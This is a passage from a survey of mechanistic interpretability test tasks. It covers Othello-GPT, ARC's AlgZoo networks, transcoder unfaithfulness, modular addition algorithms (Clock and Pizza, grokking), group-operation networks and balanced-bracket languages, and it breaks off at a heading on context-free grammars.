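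It is less clear how Othello-GPT works out the state of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes earlier work as describing a two-step procedure, in which the network updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. That could describe a short, general algorithm. But researchers who analyzed the network in 2024 found evidence that it computes the board state with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. Their best guess was that it had learned only a bag of such heuristics, though they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm.

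Local rules also appear in the step from the board to legal moves. One neuron is strongly active when square F2 is empty, F3 holds an opponent's disc and F4 holds the player's own, and it then raises the logit for F2. This is one of the 960 patterns that make up the full rule for legal moves, counting every playable square, direction and length of line. A network with 25 million weights has room to store each pattern separately, so predicting legal moves perfectly wouldn't show that it had learned anything more general. Some readers of the 2024 work replied that a large set of local rules may be close to the best method available to this architecture.

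The SAE result on Othello (9 of 180 board features recovered) comes from an early *Research Report* of 2024. It is weaker evidence against SAEs than it looks. Readers questioned the quality of its Othello network, which was not the original one, and doubted that single squares were the natural features to look for. They also pointed out that the sparsity penalty favours units that represent combinations of features, as in the A and B example in the last section.

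Later SAEs did better. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) found that early layers represent fixed properties such as the edges of the board, while deeper layers track the changing discs. It also concluded that SAEs were more informative than linear probes. In another later analysis, researchers tried to describe each SAE unit with a decision tree, a short chain of yes-or-no questions about the game. The trees were almost perfect for 36% of units in the first layer but only 7% in the sixth. Even though researchers can check against the exact board, they don't yet have a simple description of most of what happens in the deeper layers.

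### AlgZoo: predicting accuracy from the weights

ARC judges an explanation of an AlgZoo network by whether it can be used to predict the network's accuracy from its weights. The prediction should be at least as accurate as an estimate made by testing the network on random examples with the same amount of computing.

The idea is easiest to follow in a network with 10 weights, which reads two numbers and outputs the position of the second largest, in other words the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC showed that the plane of possible inputs (*x*₀, *x*₁) divides into six wedges. In each wedge, the difference between the two logits is

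$$\Delta = a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$$

where both coefficients are positive. Mistakes are possible in only two of the wedges, where *a*₀ and *a*₁ agree to about 1 part in 2,048. The network therefore goes wrong only in two thin slivers beside the line *x*₀ = *x*₁. Together they cover 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or about 1 in 13,000. It would take tens of thousands of random examples to reach the same precision.

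ARC also has a stricter test, called surprise accounting. It adds up the unexplained coincidences an explanation relies on, measured in bits. For the 10-weight network, ARC counts 14 bits for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparisons between coefficients and 22 for the two near-equalities, about 40 in total. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network during training, and it thinks 40 bits plausibly meets that standard.

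The largest network that ARC claims to understand has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's estimates for this network roughly match random sampling, though ARC is less sure of its understanding than before.

The 432-weight network shows that an algorithm that solves the task can differ from the one the network learned. In the trained network, a few neurons hold the maximum of the ten numbers with one left out. ARC built on this by hand-designing a network that computes all ten such maxima and is right 99% of the time. But the hand-built network needs 22 hidden neurons, while the trained one has only 16, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to anything in its own design.

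One reader who took up the challenge approximated four of the neurons with a linear formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that the network is always right if every input except the two largest is set to zero. This reader described the network's final state as a spiral whose angle gives the position of the answer, with a correction for which of the two numbers came first. Neither claimed a complete explanation. Much of this work relied on patterns in observed activations, whereas ARC's standard requires deriving those patterns from the weights.

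That standard is probably too strict for most purposes, since a researcher can know a good deal about how a network works without being able to calculate its error rate. But it does rule out vague explanations, which can fit almost any result, because they aren't precise enough to calculate an accuracy that matches the measured one.

### A replacement that matches the outputs for the wrong reason

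Researchers often study a large network by replacing parts of it with something easier to interpret. One such replacement is a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but takes a layer's input and predicts its output. It is therefore meant to describe the layer's computation, not just the contents of its activations. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, shows how a transcoder can produce the right outputs through a different mechanism from the layer's own.

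The original network takes the absolute value of each number in a list:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Olah set the network's weights by hand instead of training it, so the mechanism is known exactly. Each output depends on one input and uses two ReLU units, one for positive values and one for negative values. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. When Olah trained a transcoder on random sparse inputs, it learned almost exactly these units.

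He then changed the data so that about 5% of the inputs were the same list, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder memorized this list by learning an extra unit that recognizes it and outputs all three 1s at once. The original network has no such unit and processes the repeated list like any other.

The sparsity penalty causes this because the faithful method uses three active units on the repeated list, while the memorized one uses only one. It happens only when the data contains a repeated example and training includes a sparsity penalty. Co-occurring features gave the SAE in the last section a false unit for much the same reason, but here the result is a false account of how the network computes its output.

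The difference shows up when the first number in the repeated list rises slightly, which changes only the first output in the original network but all three in the transcoder, because of its extra unit. Olah therefore added a penalty for any difference between the two networks' Jacobians, the tables of how strongly each output responds to each input. This removed the memorized unit, although some of the other units remained slightly off. He describes the work as very preliminary and doubts that an exact match is the right goal in real models, because superposition affects the Jacobian too.

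The transcoder passed the test on the plain random data, so a test dataset without the repeated example would not have revealed the flaw.

### What can still establish a mechanism?

Interventions are the most widely used evidence, and He and colleagues work out how much of it a claim requires. Suppose a researcher wants to assert a claim about a mechanism with at most a probability α of being wrong. The average number of interventions needed is at least

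$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

where *D*\* measures how much information each intervention gives, on average, for telling the real mechanism apart from the most similar one that would make the claim false. With α at 5%, the numerator is about 3, so if each intervention gives 0.01 units of information, the researcher needs at least 300. If some rival would respond identically to every available intervention, *D*\* is zero and no amount of data is enough. He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in language models this way. These were narrow claims, for example about how many attention heads a circuit needs, and they say little about what the heads compute.

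Researchers can also test an explanation on inputs that nobody used to develop it, preferably ones for which rival explanations imply different results. If Othello-GPT stores local patterns separately, its mistakes should cluster on patterns that were rare in training, such as very long lines of discs. If it uses a single general procedure, it should handle a rare line about as well as a common one. Ordinary test games contain few such positions, so a researcher would have to construct them, which is easy when the rules are known.

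The most demanding evidence is a proof of performance from the weights, like the ones Gross and colleagues wrote for the largest-number networks. The mechanism makes such a proof short. In those networks, attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step in size. If the largest number is at least 3 above the other three, it therefore gets at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + 3 \times 3.4^{-3}} \approx 93\%$$

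of the attention. This one calculation covers every list with such a gap. There are only about 2,000 combinations of a largest number and a gap to the next one, compared with 16.8 million lists.

A wrong explanation can't make a valid proof false, but it will usually lead to a poor guarantee. The length of the proof also matters, because checking every list gives a perfect guarantee but no understanding. But a real proof can't use average figures like 3.4. It has to assume the worst case at each step, even if the worst cases never occur together. These allowances add up, so the proofs that used more of the mechanism gave weaker guarantees.

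## How well does modular arithmetic serve?

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. In the standard task, a network reads two numbers *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 112, and outputs (*a* + *b*) mod 113, the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 100 and 20, the answer is 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can easily run a network on all of them. As in the largest-number task, the numbers are tokens with no built-in order.

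In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to almost 100%. Researchers use the term "grokking" for this late jump from memorizing to generalizing. The networks never generalized without weight decay (a rule that keeps shrinking the weights during training) or something similar. With enough training data, the delay disappeared.

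### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm in the finished network:

1. The embedding places each number on a few circles. On the circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle *w*ₖ*a*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113. The network stores the coordinates of that point, cos(*w*ₖ*a*) and sin(*w*ₖ*a*).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the coordinates of *a* and *b* into those of *a* + *b*. If α is the angle of *a* and β the angle of *b*, this takes two identities from school trigonometry:

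$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

3. The output matrices score each candidate answer *c* by cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is right.
4. The network adds up these scores over its frequencies and picks the candidate with the highest total.

The wrap-around needs no extra step, because 113 steps around a circle lead back to the start.

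With modulus 7, *a* = 5, *b* = 4 and *k* = 1, each step is a turn of about 51.4°, so *a* is at 257° and *b* is at 206°. Their sum is 463°, and subtracting a full turn leaves 103°, the angle for 2. The candidate *c* = 2 therefore scores cos 0 = 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 are one step away and score cos 51.4°, or about 0.62, and the rest score less than zero.

With modulus 113 and *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the answers next to it score 0.9985, a gap of only about 0.0015. Using a different single frequency doesn't help, because it only changes which wrong answers score closest to the right one. At *k* = 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.9985. But it scores −0.99 at *k* = 35, so using both frequencies rules it out. The network in the paper used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, which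 is off by 16, scores about 2.6.

A network could also widen a small margin by multiplying all its logits by a constant. For a margin of 10, the constant would have to be about 6,500 with one frequency but only about 4 with these five. Weight decay penalises the larger weights needed to multiply by 6,500, which is probably why networks tend to learn several frequencies.

### The evidence for the Fourier algorithm

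Researchers call this the Fourier algorithm because Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves, reveals it in the weights. The embedding had strong waves at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of those six. The matrix from the neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues measured the neurons' activity along those directions, the sines and cosines of *w*ₖ(*a* + *b*) accounted for 93% to 98% of its variation.

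The researchers then tested the account with ablations, measuring the loss, which is lower when the network gives the right answer a higher probability. The trained network's loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with ln 113, or about 4.7, for blind guessing. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly. Deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the rest was apparently noise. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas built from sines and cosines of a single frequency raised the loss by only 3%.

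Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains this as a lottery within each neuron, where frequencies compete and the winner depends on how strong each one was at the start and how well its phases happened to line up. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that such analyses assume waves are the right description, and tries to derive the waves from the training data instead.

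The researchers could also follow the algorithm as it formed, using two measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the logits. Excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized and did not use the key frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses barely moved. The network was switching to the circles even for pairs it had already memorized. Test accuracy jumped only in the last phase, when weight decay removed the remaining memorized answers.

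*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one that achieves the same result with smaller weights. This account led to two predictions that experiments confirmed. A network that has grokked can go back to memorizing if training continues on too little data, and a network trained on an intermediate amount of data may generalize only partly.

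*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) claims that the right algorithm is present even in networks that never generalize. Its networks were trained on data with many wrong labels and were right only 0.4% of the time. The researchers extracted the phases of the waves in the weights and used them to build idealized networks, which reached 95.8% accuracy. Some of that accuracy may come from the idealization, since the researchers already knew what form the solution should take.

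### Clock and Pizza

The least certain part of the Fourier algorithm is how the network does the multiplications in step 2. An attention head can multiply, because it weights one vector by a number that depends on other tokens, but only if its attention varies with the input. Nanda and colleagues found two heads that did this, each for a single frequency.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks with and without normal attention to add modulo 59. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock and found a second one, the Pizza, in the networks with constant attention. The Pizza also starts with numbers on circles, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

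$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\cdot\left(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Its direction gives half the angle of the sum, so the network still has to double that angle. It can do this approximately without multiplying, since |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is within about 0.17 of cos 2*t*, and two ReLU units are enough to compute an absolute value. The resulting scores are

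$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. In the example with modulus 7, 5 and 4 are neighbours on the circle, so the factor is 0.90, and the right answer scores 0.34 higher than the next best. For 5 and 2, which are nearly opposite, the factor is 0.22 and the margin is 0.08. On a 12-hour clock face the method fails completely for 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8. A network can make up for this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one needn't be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, accuracy in a Pizza network fell to 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%.

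*The Clock and the Pizza* uses two measurements to distinguish the algorithms. One, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of *a* and in the embedding of *b*. In the Pizza the two responses are nearly the same, because the network adds the embeddings before processing them further. In the Clock they generally differ. The network with constant attention scored 99% and the one with normal attention scored 33%.

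Distance irrelevance measures whether the logit of the right answer depends on *a* − *b*:

$$q = \frac{\text{average spread of correct logits among pairs with the same } a-b}{\text{spread of correct logits among all pairs}}$$

*q* is zero if the logit depends only on *a* − *b*. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the other. Zhong and colleagues also isolated single circles in the network with constant attention and fitted both formulas to all its logits. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%.

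*The Clock and the Pizza* tests which training choices matter by blending constant and normal attention in different proportions. Networks with mostly normal attention learned the Clock algorithm and those with mostly constant attention learned the Pizza algorithm, with a sharp transition between the two. In wider networks the transition came at a higher proportion of normal attention, perhaps because extra width helps the MLP more than it helps attention.

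These results leave out most of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34% of the one-layer networks placed the numbers on circles, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of those algorithms for later. By trying every input, they also established that the MLP doubles the angle, but they did not work out how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) showed that the neurons do this by numerical integration, with each neuron contributing something like one thin rectangle to the area under a curve.

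### Do Clock and Pizza networks really differ?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, for instance, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 identify any number from 0 to 14. The modulus 59 is prime, so it can't be split into smaller factors this way. But a neuron with frequency 15 repeats about every 3.93 numbers, so it gives roughly the remainder after division by 4. Neurons with other frequencies narrow the answer further.

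In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, compared hundreds of networks of four kinds. Two were transformers, with constant and with normal attention. The other two had no attention and either added the two embeddings or placed them side by side. The researchers used an earlier finding that the input to a first-layer neuron, before the ReLU, is close to

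$$\cos(2\pi f a/59 + \phi_L) + \cos(2\pi f b/59 + \phi_R)$$

for some frequency *f* and phases φ_L and φ_R. They proved that if the two phases are equal in every neuron with that frequency, the neurons' inputs trace out a flat disc, the same shape that the Pizza's midpoints form. If the phases are unrelated, they form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Neither case gives a plain circle, which is what the neurons would receive if attention had already added the angles as the Clock requires.

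Both kinds of transformer and the networks that add the embeddings produced discs. Only the networks that place the embeddings side by side produced a torus. The researchers also downloaded the two original networks of Zhong and colleagues and found a disc in the one that was supposed to be a Clock. On a scale where zero means identical distributions of phases, the two kinds of transformer were about 0.02 apart, while each was about 0.1 from the networks that add. All these differences were statistically significant, so the paper is accurate in calling the transformers "nearly the same" rather than identical. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

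The disagreement is largely about where the multiplication happens. In the Clock account, it happens in the attention layer, but if the neurons receive plain sums of waves, it must happen in the MLP. The disc in the original Clock network is good evidence that it happens in the MLP. Nanda and colleagues had fitted products of waves to their neurons' activations after the ReLU. Because the ReLU creates such products from plain sums, their fit doesn't settle the question.

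The older measurements still hold despite the new result, since the correct logits of the two original networks depend on *a* − *b* to very different degrees. Two networks can start with the same shape and process it differently, and whether they count as using one algorithm or two depends on how much detail an explanation should include. The December paper also doesn't directly test the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, which used a different modulus and was trained on a much smaller share of the possible pairs.

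### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set whose elements combine in pairs to give another element of the set. The combination must be associative, one element (the identity) must change nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another group, S₅. Combining two of them means performing one after the other, and the order usually matters.

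*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) generalized the Fourier algorithm to all finite groups. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying the matrices for *a* and *b* gives the matrix for their combination. According to the paper, the network looks up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiplies them, and scores each candidate *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*)ρ(*c*⁻¹), which is largest when *c* is correct. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)), twice the score in the Fourier algorithm.

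In a network trained on S₅, two representations explained 85% of the variation in the logits, and deleting the remaining 15% didn't change the loss. Deleting the product of the larger matrices from the neurons raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. But that product accounted for only 11% of the variation in the neurons that were supposed to compute it. Most of the remaining variation in those neurons depended on *a* alone or *b* alone.

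Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same setup and came to a different conclusion, in which no matrix multiplication is necessary. In their account, each neuron checks a simple condition on the combined rearrangement, such as whether it moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The right-hand rearrangement acts first and moves that object to some place *i*. The left-hand one then moves whatever is in some place *j* to place 1. Each place is assigned a different number from 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and the neuron receives the number for *j* and the negative of the number for *i*. These cancel only if *i* = *j*, which is exactly when the condition holds. There are 25 such conditions for five objects, and together they identify the rearrangement.

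*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that neither account fully explains the networks. It reports structure that both missed, including sets of vectors in the weights that form the corners of a tetrahedron or an icosahedron, depending on the group. Like Gross and colleagues, the researchers judge explanations by the accuracy guarantees they lead to. This seems the right way to settle the dispute, because both older accounts had passed their own ablations and causal tests.

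Networks also differ in which representations they learn. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S₅ and found that both the number of representations and the particular ones learned varied. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) develops a theory of how such representations form for any finite group, but *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists which ones a network learns as an open problem.

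In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) asked whether networks trained on groups learn the concepts a mathematician would use. They found some signs that networks learn that order doesn't matter in modular addition. When they left one number out of training, the networks gave the same answer to both orders of a pair containing it more often than chance, though the answers were usually wrong. Linear probes could often detect subgroups, which are smaller groups within the larger one. But the researchers found no sign that any network treats the identity as special. A network that had never seen an element *g* in training couldn't reliably predict that combining *g* with the identity gives *g*. In the group of addition modulo 100, that rule covers only 199 of the 10,000 pairs, so training puts little pressure on a network to learn it.

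These results varied a good deal between runs. Transformers that took more than 100 passes through the data to learn S₅ showed a detectable trace of one major subgroup, while those that learned it within 20 to 50 did not. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that slower training leads to cleaner solutions. If so, the tidy algorithms reported in the literature may partly reflect researchers' preference for networks that grok.

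### Modular addition and the six criteria

Modular addition does very well on two of the six criteria. Its generating process can be written in one line, and the task is tractable because a small network solves it almost perfectly and researchers can check every input. But the process has no latent variables, because the network receives *a* and *b* directly. The circles are part of the network's solution rather than the data, so researchers can't use the dataset to check whether a tool has found them correctly.

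The main shortcut is memorization, and networks memorize first. Testing on held-out pairs detects this less reliably than it appears to, because *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* and some test pairs are training pairs in reverse order. A network that had memorized its training pairs and ignored their order would get about 30% of the test pairs right in Nanda and colleagues' experiment, and about 90% in the December 2025 comparison, which used 90% of the pairs for training. Researchers can prevent this by putting both orders of a pair on the same side of the split.

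Modular arithmetic gives researchers few independent controls. They can change the modulus, the amount of training data or how often each number appears, but not how several hidden properties relate to each other.

Modular arithmetic has little interacting structure. A single layer solves it, and the network processes the five frequencies separately until it adds their scores. This makes the task a poor test for tools that trace long chains of computation.

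Modular arithmetic also lacks natural statistics, since every number is equally common and none belongs to a broader category. It is close to the worst task for testing an SAE because its features aren't sparse and don't require superposition. Every number has a position on every circle, and the network has 128 dimensions for the ten coordinates that the sum requires.

*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) extends modular arithmetic by having the network combine a whole sequence of group elements, so each step can use the result of the one before. A recurrent network can solve this task without needing more neurons for longer sequences. This looks like the most promising extension because it keeps the known rule and adds a chain of steps.

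Modular exponentiation is much harder. In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) trained four-layer networks to compute *aᵇ* mod *c*, with *a* and *b* up to a million and *c* up to 100. This gives about 10¹⁴ possible inputs, too many to check them all. The best networks reached about 80% accuracy on the test set. Accuracy rose in steps. For the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92, it went from 20% to 100% within the same 25 rounds of training. But the number embeddings had no clear structure that would explain this, and the one circuit the researchers isolated was for exponentiation without the modulus.

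Defenders of modular addition can reply that its simplicity exposed the disagreements. Zhong and colleagues could compare two formulas with all 205,379 logits of a network, and the December 2025 team could train hundreds of networks and also look inside the original ones. Nobody can do this for a behaviour of a large language model, where a plausible circuit that passes a few ablations may never be compared with another explanation. Stander and colleagues similarly conclude from their dispute with Chughtai and colleagues that it is very hard to be confident about an explanation, even in a setting this simple.

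That is a good argument for using the task to test how researchers reason about mechanisms, including what they accept as proof. It doesn't make the task a good test of SAEs, and it offers no evidence about how language models add numbers. It is also a little worrying that the first large comparison of the two mechanisms came two and a half years after the Clock and Pizza paper, even though the networks have only one layer and fewer than 13,000 possible inputs.

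## How well do synthetic grammars serve?

Synthetic grammars give a network hidden variables to infer and a chain of steps to work through, whereas modular addition has no hidden variables and hardly any steps. A grammar is a set of rules for producing strings of symbols, and the rules give each string a structure that isn't visible in the string. To predict the next symbol well, a network usually has to recover part of that structure. Researchers mostly use balanced brackets, probabilistic context-free grammars and hidden Markov processes.

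### Balanced brackets and the counting shortcut

A Dyck language is a set of strings of correctly nested brackets, such as "([])" but not "([)]". The depth at any point is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed. With one kind of bracket, a string is valid if its depth never falls below zero and ends at zero. With several kinds, each closing bracket must also match the most recent bracket that is still open. A program can check this by putting each opening bracket on a stack, a pile where only the top item is accessible, and removing it when its partner appears. Researchers can therefore compute the depth, the contents of the stack and the partner of every bracket, and look for each in a network.

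One common task is to classify bracket strings as valid or invalid. With a single kind of bracket, a network can take a shortcut and only compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets. It would then wrongly accept "())(", which has two of each but is invalid because its depth (1, 0, −1, 0) goes below zero.

Random test strings rarely expose this. Of the 1,048,576 strings of length 20, 17.6% have equal counts and 1.6% are valid. On a test set of half valid strings and half random invalid ones, the counting rule misclassifies only the 16.3% of invalid strings that have equal counts, so it scores about 92%. A researcher might mistake a network that follows the counting rule exactly for one that has learned nesting imperfectly.

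Giving every invalid string equal numbers of opening and closing brackets cuts the counting rule's accuracy to 50%, but a rule that checks only the first and last brackets would still be right about 90% of the time. This is because 55% of those invalid strings start with a closing bracket, and many others end with an opening one. Better negative examples, such as "())(()", have equal counts, start with an opening bracket and end with a closing one. There are 31,824 of these at length 20. On a test set that uses only these as invalid strings, both rules do no better than chance. The training data needs such examples too, because without them a network can fit the data without learning nesting.

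In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately left the shortcut in. They trained 270 small transformers on a million bracket strings for which the counting and nesting rules always give the same answer, then tested them on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on strings like those used in training. On the new strings, one group rejected nearly everything, as the nesting rule requires, and another accepted nearly everything. A small third group accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. That rule can't explain the group's accuracy on familiar data, because it would accept half of the invalid strings there. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks suppress it only on familiar inputs.

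One-layer networks never learned nesting. Two- and three-layer networks learned either nesting or counting, depending on the training settings and the random starting point. Weight decay pushed two-layer networks towards nesting but three-layer networks towards counting, so regularization doesn't necessarily favour the same rule in every architecture.

Li and colleagues could often predict from a network's attention patterns on familiar data which rule it would follow. Some heads separated positions with negative depth from the rest, and networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule. Yet ablation showed that some of these heads worked against the nesting rule rather than carrying it out.

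A shortcut can also mislead researchers about a network that does the task properly. In one three-layer classifier, researchers concluded that some heads compared the counts of opening and closing brackets and another looked for places where the nesting failed. They tested this account by swapping activations between strings it treated as equivalent. It recovered 88% of the difference in loss between the intact network and one scored on shuffled labels. The figure rose to 93% when they added that the counting heads also check whether the first bracket is an opening one. The researchers noted that they couldn't have known from the first score alone that anything was missing, because the two versions agree on most random strings.

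Their most detailed account recovered 72% but left a loss of 1.22, whereas giving every string the same probability of being valid would have produced a loss of about 0.57. The researchers attributed this to the network's extreme confidence, which makes a few wrong answers raise the loss sharply. That is fair, but it also means the percentage is a poor guide to how much they had explained.

### Does the network use a stack?

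In the other common task, a network reads the start of a string and predicts the next bracket. A closing bracket must match the type of the most recent bracket still open (the top of the stack). In a random valid string of 20 brackets, an average of 55% of the closing brackets come directly after their partner, so the network can predict their type by copying that of the previous bracket. Researchers therefore often measure accuracy only on closing brackets at least ten positions from their partner.

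Early studies reported attention heads that attend from each closing bracket to the top of the stack. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that this was not typical. In its main experiment, two-layer networks trained on strings with two kinds of bracket and a depth of at most four all reached at least 97% accuracy, but their attention varied widely. Across 40 random starting points, the average squared difference between two networks' attention patterns on the same string was about 2.2, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Networks with attention fixed to be uniform still reached over 99% accuracy.

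Uniform attention can work because closed pairs can cancel out. Suppose the first layer has labelled each bracket with its type and depth, and the second layer adds up one vector per bracket. For every matching pair, let

$$w_{\text{open}}\,v_{\text{open}} + w_{\text{close}}\,v_{\text{close}} = 0$$

where *v* is a bracket's vector and *w* its attention weight before normalization. After "([]", the two square brackets cancel and only the vector for "(" is left, so the next closing bracket must be ")". If several brackets are still open, their depth labels tell the MLP which one is on top. The weights can take almost any values as long as the vectors compensate, so the attention pattern may reveal very little about the algorithm.

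Wen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a two-layer network of this kind can be right on strings of any length only if closed pairs of brackets cancel out. Otherwise, enough closed pairs would eventually outweigh the brackets that are still open. The researchers then penalized the network during training for changing its prediction when closed pairs were added to the front of a string. This improved accuracy on strings about 16 times longer than those in training, which is good evidence that cancellation matters in practice.

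The more recent *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) did find the stack-like pattern, in two-layer networks trained on 20 kinds of bracket with depths up to ten. In the second layer, closing brackets gave at least 98% of their attention to the matching opening bracket. In harder versions of the task, blocking that single link lowered long-distance accuracy by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about one. Patching results were consistent with this, since a correct activation restored the right answer only if it came from the second attention step or later.

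The choice of dataset may explain part of the disagreement. With two types and four depths, there are eight kinds of open bracket, and a network with 50 dimensions can easily give each its own direction. With 20 types and ten depths, there are 200 kinds for at most 64 dimensions, so a network that added them all up would need superposition. Looking up the one bracket that matters may then be easier. This is a conjecture, because the networks differed in other ways and Wen and colleagues also saw varied attention on other Dyck distributions. Researchers could test it by changing only the number of bracket types. If it holds, a slightly larger language would give a more readable mechanism.

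*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes an alternative to looking up a partner or cancelling pairs. Its hand-built transformer handles one kind of bracket, nested at most two deep. It first marks brackets whose partner is right next to them, as in the middle of "(())", and then looks for pairs among the rest. The string is valid if this leaves no bracket unpaired.

### What a network represents and what it uses

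Sharma and colleagues also trained linear probes that could read the depth and the distance between brackets from the residual stream, but removing the corresponding directions had almost no effect on accuracy. In the harder versions of the task, the probe's estimate of depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true value, and removing the depth direction had no effect.

When the researchers intervened on the queries and keys, they found that the networks use depth to help steer attention to the right bracket. The probes read the residual stream in the second layer, by which point the networks may already have used this information. Probes can therefore be misleading about what a network uses, and the result of an ablation depends heavily on where researchers carry it out.

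Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on networks that had learned brackets, arithmetic expressions and a simple English-like grammar. Some SAE units matched known properties of the input, but changing them didn't always affect the network's output. The results also depended heavily on the training settings.

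Simplified descriptions can fail too, especially on new kinds of input. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the same 20 bracket types and ten depths, then simplified the second layer's queries and keys by keeping only their main directions. With four directions, the simplified copy made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures, but it often disagreed with the original on new structures, where the original stayed almost perfect. Even with eight directions, the copy did poorly at depths 11 and 12, which the original could handle.

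The main directions seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether the depth is odd or even. These are enough for the easier strings, but the harder ones require finer distinctions that account for little of the variation. Another simplification, which gave all the attention to the highest-scoring bracket, erred in the opposite direction, doing slightly better than the original model on deeper strings. Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested networks trained on Java code on other programming languages, but not when they tested them on more deeply nested Java.

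Some networks trained on brackets are easier to interpret. *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a transformer that turns one balanced string into another according to a rule from combinatorics. Its attention first goes to the deepest positions, then often moves to neighbouring positions in order of decreasing depth. The output depends on the order in which the network visits positions, which may be why attention is more informative here than in tasks where the answer is a single bracket type.

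### Context-free grammars

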